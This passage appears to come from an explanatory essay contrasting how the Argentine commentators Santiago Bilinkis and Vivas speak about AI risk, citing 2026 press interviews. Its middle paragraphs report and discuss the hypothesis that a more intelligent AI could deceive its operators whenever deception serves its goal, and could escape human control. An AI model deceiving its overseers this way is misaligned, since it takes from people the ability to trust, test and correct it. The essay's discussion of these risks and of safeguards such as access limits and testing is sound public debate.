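Santiago Bilinkis, another Argentine who explains AI to the public, has a somewhat similar background. He studied economics at San Andrés, where Vivas later taught, and co-founded Officenet, an office-supplies company that the American chain Staples bought. He and the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman wrote a book that Penguin Random House describes as a conversation about the origins, uses and risks of AI.

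In late 2026 Bilinkis was far more alarmed about AI than Vivas. Aponte's *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos* (2026) reported in October that Bilinkis considered AI potentially one of the greatest risks to humanity and could not imagine what the world would be like in two years. According to El Ciudadano's *Alguien debería frenar esto* (2026), he had warned that an AI more intelligent than people would easily deceive them. He told Hadad that it was ridiculous to expect humans to set the rules for something smarter than themselves (*Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*, 2026). He still thought there was time to debate limits, and he called for regulation.

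Bilinkis argues that people control other animals largely because they are more intelligent, and could lose that position to a more intelligent machine. Even without being conscious or having feelings, a system could deceive its operators if deception helped it achieve its goal, so Vivas's assurance that AI only simulates intelligence doesn't address this argument. A better reply would be that people can limit what such a system has access to, or test it well enough to catch deception before they rely on it.

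The two men were also answering different questions. Bilinkis was discussing the future of humanity when Argentine newspapers were covering the subject prominently. In September, for example, Lanzi (2026), in *¿Existe más de un 10% de probabilidad*, asked several specialists how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Vivas's traceable interviews from 2026 are about business, and none includes a statement on loss of control or catastrophic risk. He may well have discussed these risks elsewhere, so this doesn't show that he dismisses them. He came closest to the subject in 2023, when he told Ticmas that people could use AI for good or ill. That warning is about how people use the technology, while Bilinkis also worries about what it might do by itself.
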